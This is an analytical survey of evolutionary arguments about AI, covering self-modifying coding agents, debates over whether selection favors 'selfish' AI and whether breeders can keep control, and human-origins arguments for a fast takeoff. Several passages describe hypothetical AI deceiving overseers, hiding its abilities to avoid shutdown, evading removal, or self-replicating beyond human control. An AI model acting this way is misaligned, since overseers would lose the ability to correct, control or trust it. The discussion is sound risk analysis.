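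Researchers soon changed parts of the cycle that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how productive all of an agent's descendants are. A breeder can thus select directly for evolvability. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself change.

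### Informed proposals and random mutations

A language model can make changes that random mutation would almost never produce. Suppose a 200-character program would work if one particular "max" became "min". If a mutation replaced two randomly chosen characters, each with a random choice from the other 94 characters on a keyboard, the chance of this change would be about one in 176 million. A language model can make it in one attempt, because it has learned what "max" and "min" do. It can also read an error message, or replace a whole method with a different one.

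An informed proposal may still be wrong, so selection and variety remain necessary. In one comparison by Georgiev and colleagues, a cheap language model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also included cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models suggested different approaches. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

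*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The systems most often adjusted a number in the program. Changes to the program's structure or efficiency were less common but more likely to help. About 30 percent of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 rounds, but the final program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, so most of the proposed programs were not among its ancestors.

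The programs also adapted to the tests used to select them. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from programming contests and scored them again on hidden tests. On one problem, one system's programs gained 1,606 rating points, while another's lost 1,610 even though their public score had gone up. Informed proposals can speed up adaptation, but its direction still depends on the evaluator.

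### Whether AI systems on the market evolve

AI companies also select among variants of their systems, but customers, competitors and governments influence which systems succeed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary because companies and users adapt them to different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, even when they train a system from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because more people buy, copy or imitate them.

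Hendrycks expects this competition to favor "selfish" AI, meaning systems whose behavior spreads them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and may earn more money, so other companies copy it. Companies that have a person check every decision may also lose to those that don't. If AI systems design their successors, many generations could pass within minutes. A few careful developers could not prevent selfish AI from spreading, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

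Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Likewise, GPT-5 exists because developers decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with slight variations.

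Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they define it by who controls reproduction. A domesticated system may still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI, but that danger comes from what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich would expect selfishness only if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human control.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that commercial competition must make AI less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines, and regulators and courts punish negligence. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has more uses and its workings are harder to understand.

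However, customers can select only for what they notice. A plane crash is obvious, but they may not notice that an AI system has cut corners. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread merely by appearing useful. The aviation comparison therefore works best for failures that people can detect and trace to a particular system.

An intelligent AI system might also understand how people select systems and hide traits that people would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the hiding cannot explain how selfishness first evolves. This is a fair reply to an argument about natural selection, but it doesn't rule out that training could produce such behavior in some other way, a possibility they set aside.

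### Who controls reproduction

In their 2026 paper, Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem selection. The experiments and AI systems above combine the two in different ways:

| System | Source of variants | What gets a variant copied | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's bacteria | Random mutation | Fast growth on glucose | Set the conditions and transfer cells without choosing among them |
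| Tierra | Random errors | Copying quickly and avoiding removal | Set the rules of the simulated computer |
| Avida | Random errors | Copying quickly, with extra speed for useful functions | Choose the functions to reward |
| AlphaEvolve | Language model | A high score | Write the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model | A high score and few earlier offspring | Choose the benchmark and the rule for picking parents |

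Müller and colleagues think that the Darwin Gödel Machine brings AI closer to ecosystem selection. Boudry classes it as breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. The published design supports Boudry's view, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents in the archive, and ran the agents in isolated environments.

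The more important disagreement is whether breeders can stay in control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with farm animals, which have mostly been bred for traits, such as milk yield, that don't help them escape human control. AI companies select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions.

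Boudry replies that developers have bred chess programs for skill for decades, and that the programs are no harder to control even though they now easily beat the best human players. This is good evidence that ability in one task does not automatically bring a desire for power. But a chess program can affect only the game, so it is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and use other computers.

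Imperfect control also becomes more difficult over time, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Suppose that 1 percent of a group of self-copying AI programs are good at evading removal, and that defenders remove 99 percent of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones. About a third of the survivors are then evasive. If the survivors copy themselves until the group is back to its original size and the defenders try again, about 96 percent of the remaining programs are evasive. For this reason, Müller and colleagues want people to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

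They also argue that control is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose trained weights are public, so users, hobbyists and criminals all influence which versions spread. Even if a company selects for obedience, someone else may later select for the ability to hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry compares this to the way countless medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan. He argues that these people are still acting as breeders, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. His reply shows that decentralized selection can still be deliberate, but no single breeder could then stop a harmful version from spreading.

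People could also lose control without blind selection taking over. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems might plan their successors according to explicit criteria. These systems would no longer be domesticated, but their evolution would depend on their own foresight. The systems' goals would then matter more than the difference between breeder and ecosystem selection.

### How near ecosystem selection is

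Boudry argued in a commentary that the 2026 paper by Müller and colleagues overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Müller and colleagues had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, but Boudry pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have always been under human control.

Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant the comparison as a case for regulating known dangers before a disaster. They also argued that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, which may not reveal rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. They added that deception could help AI systems influence people and gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Because the possible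 harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits, and did so for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He also objects that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He argues that today's language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because their deceptive answers do not help them reproduce.

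His comparison with breeders is weaker where a single failure could spread, because a company may run millions of copies of the same AI system, while a badly bred dog can hurt only the people and animals near it. His point about deception is stronger. Selection can favor deception only if deceptive systems leave more copies, and he notes that companies now usually respond to deceptive behavior by retraining the system.

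Some AI systems have already copied themselves, but ecosystem selection also requires the copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI deployments for five properties: the ability to create copies, lasting inheritance of features such as memories or code, ways of producing variants, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents can create new versions only within a cycle that people set up and have limited access to the outside world. It would come much closer to ecosystem selection if its agents could rent computers and start copies of themselves on them. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without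 supervision.

Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks some will probably escape eventually or be released on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the others. Müller and colleagues are more worried, because self-copying systems would compete with people for resources and could do serious harm without being more intelligent than humans, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behavior of mammals without having a brain.

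## The argument from human origins to a sudden leap in AI

In Lenski's experiment, one population of bacteria gained a major new ability more than 10,000 generations after a mutation that prepared the way for it. Human origins may be a much larger case of the same pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that brains improved slowly for hundreds of millions of years until a few more changes produced a species that could reach the Moon. He thinks AI could make a similar leap.

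Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of early humans but have never met an intelligent being. The believer predicts that brains with language will design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection can. The skeptic, who sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong, objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. The skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with early humans, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas.

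In the comments below the dialogue, Yudkowsky agreed that this was a surface analogy and proved nothing. He had wanted to show how absurd human intelligence would have seemed in advance. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, went further and treated human evolution as evidence. Together, the two works support an argument with five premises:

1. Humans and chimpanzees differ little in their genes and in the basic design of their brains.
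2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. Much of this difference comes from better brains, so near some threshold a small improvement in a brain brings a large gain in ability.
4. Intelligence did not become much harder to improve as hominins grew more intelligent.
5. AI has a similar threshold, and an AI that passes it can improve itself faster and faster.

If all five are true, AI might have a very fast takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect.

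### How small the difference was

A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky is largely right that its anatomy is much the same. He attributes the similarity to how slowly complicated organs evolve. When a mutation is useful only alongside another, selection can't favor it until the other is common. Long chains of such mutations take many generations, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees.

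The genetic difference is harder to interpret. Five percent of a genome of about 3 billion letters is roughly 150 million. Most of these differences probably have no effect, but biologists do not know how many of the rest changed the brain, or by how much.

Comparing only living species also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Chimpanzees are our relatives, not our ancestors, and the species between us and our common ancestor are extinct. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) notes that *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and that it spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. If *Homo erectus* and a few australopithecines were still alive, people would see several steps between chimpanzees and themselves.

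Those steps were still quick compared with the whole history of animals. Alexander scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian down to the history of AI, which he starts in 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans become about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and the two histories need not run in proportion. But it shows how a change can have many intermediate stages and still leave people little time to respond.

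### Whether intelligence became harder to improve

Yudkowsky's fourth premise answers the common objection that each gain in intelligence might be far harder to achieve than the last. If each gain had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it took no longer. Yudkowsky admits that the steps may not be equal in size, since paleontologists did not name these species to mark equal gains in intelligence.

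He finds further evidence in how much energy a brain uses. Suppose a mutation lets a hominin do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favor a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting because each unit of light costs less.

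The mathematics of selection also limits how far the benefits can have fallen. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. In a population of size *N*, this takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives a 3 percent reproductive advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which would take about 875 generations. If the advantage is only 0.03 percent, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time rises to 87,500 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, the evolution of intelligence would almost have stopped.

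However, all this evidence concerns fitness, which can rise much more than ability does. If hominins preferred the cleverest mate, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest could have had many more children. Yudkowsky grants that sexual selection would weaken his inference, because an AI working on a scientific problem gains no such advantage from being slightly better than its rivals. He also accepts that the benefits of larger brains may have leveled off recently, which would fit the shrinking of human brains since the late Ice Age. The premise is reasonable up to the human level, but we cannot tell from fossils how hard it is to go beyond that level.

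Yudkowsky gets from human evolution to a leap in AI by adding feedback. Natural selection improved hominin brains from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would become better at redesigning. He illustrates the possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that split an average of *k* further atoms. Such a reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. With a *k* of 0.9994, about a tenth of a percent lower, the reaction would have died out.

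Although Yudkowsky says he does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, the comparison is useful because it shows that researchers would have to measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both contributed to their own improvement in 2025, but neither ran long enough, or changed enough of its own design, to show whether the process would sustain itself.

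### Brains or culture

Critics of Yudkowsky's third premise accept that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, but they attribute most of the difference to culture. *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for most of its roughly 300,000 years. The people who reached the Moon had no better brains than their Ice Age ancestors, but they had writing, mathematics and the recorded work of many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans became dominant more through this accumulated knowledge than through individual problem-solving. Chimpanzees even do better than people on some tests of working memory.

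Humans have symbolic language and build on one another's technology, which Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". On this account, AI could become much more capable than humans, but it could not gain the same advantage over us by starting to accumulate knowledge, because we already do so.

A small change in the brain could still have started the accumulation of culture. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes after an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, which is 10 when *p* is 90 percent, 20 when it is 95 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent. A modest improvement in learning can therefore make knowledge last much longer, which gives people more time to add to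 it.

This calculation is for one skill. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so as learning improved, skills might have become teachable one after another. Culture as a whole could then have grown more smoothly than any single part of it.

Yudkowsky gives two replies to the cultural explanation. First, culture needs capable individuals. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if engineers connected their brains to let them pass skills directly to one another. Second, humans may be only just past the threshold for culture. People share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy complete skills and make thousands of copies of their best thinker. If humans are 1 percent of the way to perfect sharing, AI has a lot of room to surpass us.

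But the first 1 percent might have mattered most. A group that can pass on a little knowledge may far outperform one that can pass on none, while perfect sharing might add much less. Yudkowsky cites the printing press as evidence against this, because it improved an existing way of sharing knowledge and large gains followed.

More recently, a large group of OpenAI agents shared their findings while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. People could not exchange and use so many results in that time. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI can accumulate knowledge faster than humans, but it does not show how much the sharing contributed, because there was no comparison in which the agents worked separately.

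Culture explains what humans have achieved since the late Ice Age better than brains do, because knowledge grew enormously while the average brain shrank. Brains better explain why our ancestors could begin to accumulate so much knowledge when chimpanzees could not. The third premise is therefore partly right. A small change in brains may have had a huge effect, but much of that effect came through cultural accumulation, which AI can already draw on.

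Culture also affects who would benefit from a leap. A critic commenting on *Surprised by Brains* pointed out that chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains because the two species did not interbreed. Human inventions, by contrast, spread through imitation. If one company discovers a better way to train AI, its competitors may copy it, so a leap need not leave one system far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved algorithms in their own brains. Both can be right, since the critic's point applies to competition among AI systems and Yudkowsky's applies to competition between AI systems and humans.

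### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply to the argument from human origins is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection favored traits that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in their own surroundings, and skill at technology was never one of them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or at accumulating culture could therefore have remained unused for millions of years. Once such skills began to increase fitness in the human lineage, selection could improve them quickly.

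Selection is also poor at favoring abilities whose benefits come later or go to a whole group. Accumulated knowledge eventually helped humans take over the world, but an individual who taught others may have gained very little by it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems now and can plan ahead. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, Christiano expects them to make it as soon as they can. He also expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy.

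Alexander compares evolution, on this account, to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the company opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit from the start would have hired salespeople while its products were still mediocre, so its sales would not have jumped this way.

In a 2021 exchange that Alexander summarizes, Yudkowsky replied that nobody had selected humans for building nuclear power plants either. Selection had favored making stone tools and outwitting other people, yet the resulting brains could handle physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that some modest changes to a brain must bring gains in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might come across one. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but denied that a system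 with 95 percent of the necessary ideas must have even 10 percent of the effect. He argued that Bitcoin had no predecessor a year earlier that used most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Developments since then support part of Christiano's reply, since weaker systems have come first. AI companies have sold a long series of useful but limited systems, and customers were already using AlphaEvolve to improve programs in 2026. This does not settle whether a leap will follow, because Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to come first. He disputes only that their effects must come close to those of later systems.

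### What developers might overlook

Christiano's argument also requires developers to keep finding the important improvements, which Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts. Ngo very roughly estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

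His first question matters because there are several possible reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture, and Ngo estimated how likely each was to be the main one. Culture may not be useful to animals that lack other mental and social skills (40 percent). It may be useful, but selection may not favor it directly (45 percent). Or it may require abilities too complex for chimpanzees to evolve easily (15 percent). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's account well. Under the other two, usefulness could rise abruptly once an animal or an AI had the right combination of skills, even if selection or developers had favored usefulness all along.

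Developers can also neglect a good idea for years. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple networks, in 1969. Computing power kept growing in the meantime, which can make the gains from a late discovery more sudden. For example, an idea that triples the ability computing power provides would add 20 units if researchers found it when that ability was 10 units, but 2,000 if they found it at 1,000 units. But Ngo notes that computing power and ideas may instead substitute for each other, in which case steady growth in computing would smooth out the effect of late discoveries.

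Even developers who know what they want may be unable to train for it. They set the goal, but the training process adjusts the network's weights. If usefulness is hard to measure, developers may train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over. Any usefulness would then be a by-product of selection for something else, much as the human ability to do science was a by-product of selection for fitness.

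As a small example of this, contest programs improved on public tests but did worse on the hidden tests of Pelleriti and colleagues. Developers can also notice the problem by using hidden tests like these. An oversight would have to last a long time, affect all the leading developers and hide a large improvement to cause a leap like the human one. Ngo himself moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

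### A test based on world output

Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if it does not. Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

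AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological change, applied a more general version of the test to the past. It looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such a jump only between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Slow takeoff has therefore been the usual pattern, although estimates of output for those early periods are very uncertain.

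Whether AI passes the test depends on how fast its own output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3 percent a year. The table sets human output in year 0 at 100 and lets AI output triple every year:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
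| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 |

Output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and then doubles again in a single year, so this is barely a slow takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was about 12 percent of human output. Total output would have grown by only about 26 percent in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. AI output can therefore fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even if it rises exponentially with no discontinuity.

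Yudkowsky doubts that output would give much warning, because regulators might keep capable AI systems off the roads and out of hospitals for years, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide its abilities. Alexander adds an example without hidden abilities or discontinuities, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a minor journal, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

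The test measures effects on the economy, so it helps people estimate how much time governments and companies will have to respond. It is less useful for finding out whether AI research has crossed a threshold. By late 2026 neither doubling had happened, so the test had not yet shown which view was right. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

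### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave a further warning, of a "sharp left turn". He expects AI's abilities to extend quickly to many new tasks at some point, while the methods that made earlier systems behave well stop working. He supported this with the example of human origins. Natural selection had favored humans who left many descendants, but humans invented contraception once they became capable enough.

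The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Every animal learns a great deal during its life, but most of this knowledge disappears when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes but have to start learning again. Human culture partly removed this limitation, because children could learn what their parents had found out.

Culture let humans pass on learning that had mostly been lost when each generation died. Pope roughly estimated how much this sped up the growth of knowledge. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes.

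Pope argued that AI developers spend most of their computing power on training large models, which learn directly from knowledge that people have already collected. They don't train billions of networks and discard what each has learned to make one small change to the design. He knew of AI experiments that put 10 to 40 times as much computing into learning as into the search for a better learner, but none that came close to evolution's ratio of a billion to one.

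Pope also questioned what contraception shows about AI. He argued that modern people each learn their values while growing up in the modern world, rather than carrying Stone Age values into it. Comparing them with Stone Age people would therefore be like comparing two separately trained systems, not one system's behavior before and after release. Pope also listed eight methods for making AI behave well and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to make any of the methods fail catastrophically.

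One reply to Pope is that general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time. If culture alone caused the leap, this timing is a coincidence that needs explaining. Some scientists and inventors have also made far more progress than most people with access to the same culture, which suggests that individual ability matters too. A defender of Pope could answer that general reasoning and cumulative culture evolved together because each made the other more useful.

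AI systems may also lose more of what they learn than Pope assumes. A language model can work out something new while doing a task, but its weights usually stay the same, so the discovery is lost unless someone stores it, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. Sharing findings, as the OpenAI agents did, avoids some of this loss. Wider use of such methods could speed up AI progress, though probably by much less than culture sped up human progress, because companies already train their models on so much human knowledge.

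Pope thought a fast takeoff might still happen if AI contributed more than people to AI research, or if AI systems deliberately gathered new data to improve their own skills. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, because researchers can already experiment with early forms of both. His argument is convincing against the claim that AI must repeat the human pattern, but it does not show whether AI will make a sudden leap for a different reason.

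### Two kinds of search

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects to a different part of the comparison. He separates the search for a learning algorithm from the learning that the algorithm then does:

| | Human origins | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a learning algorithm | Natural selection changes genes that shape the brain | Researchers design and test training methods |
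| Learning | A brain learns during one person's life | A network learns during training |

Many arguments compare natural selection with the training of a network, although the two are in different rows of the table. In these arguments, an automatic search does most of the designing of an intelligent mind, and people understand little of the result. Byrnes thinks people are more likely to design the learning algorithm themselves. Unlike natural selection, they can understand why a method works, borrow a part from another system or replace the whole design.

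On this view, the small genetic changes that separated humans from chimpanzees correspond to small changes in AI training methods. A leap like the human one would then happen when researchers trained a new model with a better method. Human origins would give no particular reason to expect a sudden jump partway through a training run.

In 2021, Anson Ho listed seven similarities and seven differences between evolution and AI development, grouped by whether they concern the search for a learning algorithm, the learning itself or the effects on the world. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about effects, since it starts from what humans achieved, while Christiano's reply is about the search for a learning algorithm. Ho concluded that such comparisons can make a forecast plausible but are too loose to give precise numbers.

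The division between human designers and automatic search has become less clear since Byrnes and Ho wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine automatically searches among designs for coding agents, but not among designs for the language model inside them. To resemble the evolution of brains more closely, such a system would also have to redesign how the model learns. Each new design would then need its own training run, so searching through thousands of designs would be very expensive unless tests on small models can show which ones will work at full size.

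## Dates and rankings of difficulty calculated from evolution

Ho thought comparisons with evolution were too loose to give precise numbers, but other forecasters have used them to calculate dates and to rank abilities by how hard they will be to build. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Matching computers to animal brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power it would take to do the work of a brain and then asked when that much power would become cheap. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that a human retina checks about a million points for edges or movement ten times a second. A robot's vision program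 needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

Moravec compared this figure with the speed of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no independent way to measure the fraction, and a different one would have supported a different estimate.

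Moravec expected, from the falling price of computing, that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030. He was right, as by 2025 a graphics card that sold for about $2,000 could do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls an earlier version of the forecast, from 1988, "remarkably accurate".

Moravec also forecast what robots would do with this power. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he described four generations of robots, using the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. A reptile-like robot would follow its program and keep banging its elbow. One that learned like a small mammal would gradually switch to its other arm. A monkey-like robot would rehearse the job in a simulation and avoid the collision from the start, and a human-like robot could also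 reason about what it was doing. He revised the dates in *Robots, After All* (2003).

| Robot | Instructions per second (2003 estimate) | Date forecast in 1991 | Date forecast in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 10 billion | 2000–2010 | 2020 |
| Mouse-like | 300 billion | 2010–2020 | About 2033 |
| Monkey-like | 10 trillion | 2020–2030 | About 2043 |
| Human-like | 300 trillion | 2030–2040 | About 2053 |

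The interviewer in *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) pointed out that human-level robots were predicted to be forty years away in 1988 and were still predicted to be forty years away ten years later. Moravec's history of his own forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), shows that one reason was his rising estimate of the computing power needed, which went from 1 trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s.

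Moravec used evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. In 2003 he wrote that animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and that robots made similar progress in about 20 years. Our ancestors took another 350 million years to become human, so at the same relative pace robots would need another 35 years. He had found a similar ratio in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), where he compared the memory of large computers with the size of the largest nervous systems. The computers' memory grew about as much each decade as the nervous systems had grown every 100 million years.

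This is a next-stage forecast with dates. It treats the guppy as a stage on the way to humans, although natural selection was not directed toward humans during those 350 million years. Much of that time produced adaptations, such as lungs and warm blood, that a robot does not need.

Moravec predicted that by 2020 lizard-like robots would be programmable for almost any simple chore, but robots had not reached that level by late 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. Moravec had learned from earlier machines that customers expect about six months without a serious mistake, so a robot that does ten chores a day would have to get about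 1,800 right in a row. Even so, at least one business, in San Francisco, offers cleaning by humanoid robots (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*).

Machine reasoning advanced ahead of robotics. Moravec partly expected this, because he thought separate reasoning programs would become superhuman while robots slowly acquired the skills of animals. But he also thought these programs would lack common sense until engineers joined them to a robot's model of the physical world. Language models have instead learned a good deal of common sense from text, without a body.

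### Whether older skills are harder to build

Moravec noticed that computers could play checkers like an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by how long ago each skill evolved. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought we are not very good at it. In his view, it seems hard only because we had no better reasoners to compare ourselves with.

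In 1998 Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

AI can now do most of the tasks that Hans Moravec placed in the foothills of his landscape of human abilities, such as proving theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification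 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By contrast, in results published two months before the proof, Figure's robots failed to finish almost half of their attempts at ordinary housework.

That contrast is just what Moravec's ranking predicts. Other skills fit it less well:

| Skill | How long people or their ancestors have had it | When AI roughly matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Thousands of years | By the 1950s |
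| Chess | About 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Recognizing objects by sight | Hundreds of millions of years | 2010s |
| Written conversation | About 5,000 years for writing, far longer for language | Early 2020s |
| Research mathematics | More than 2,000 years | 2026, on some famous problems |
| Housework in an unfamiliar home | Hundreds of millions of years for movement | Not by late 2026 |

AI could recognize objects years before it could do research mathematics. If a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it is to build, object recognition should have come near the end, along with housework. Robots have also made uneven progress within movement. As the title of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) indicates, they can already do some athletic things, while laundry remains harder.

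A table like this can also mislead, because its author chooses the rows. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks on which people and computers differ, which makes it seem that whatever is easy for one is hard for the other. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) accepts a weaker version of the paradox, that a task's difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

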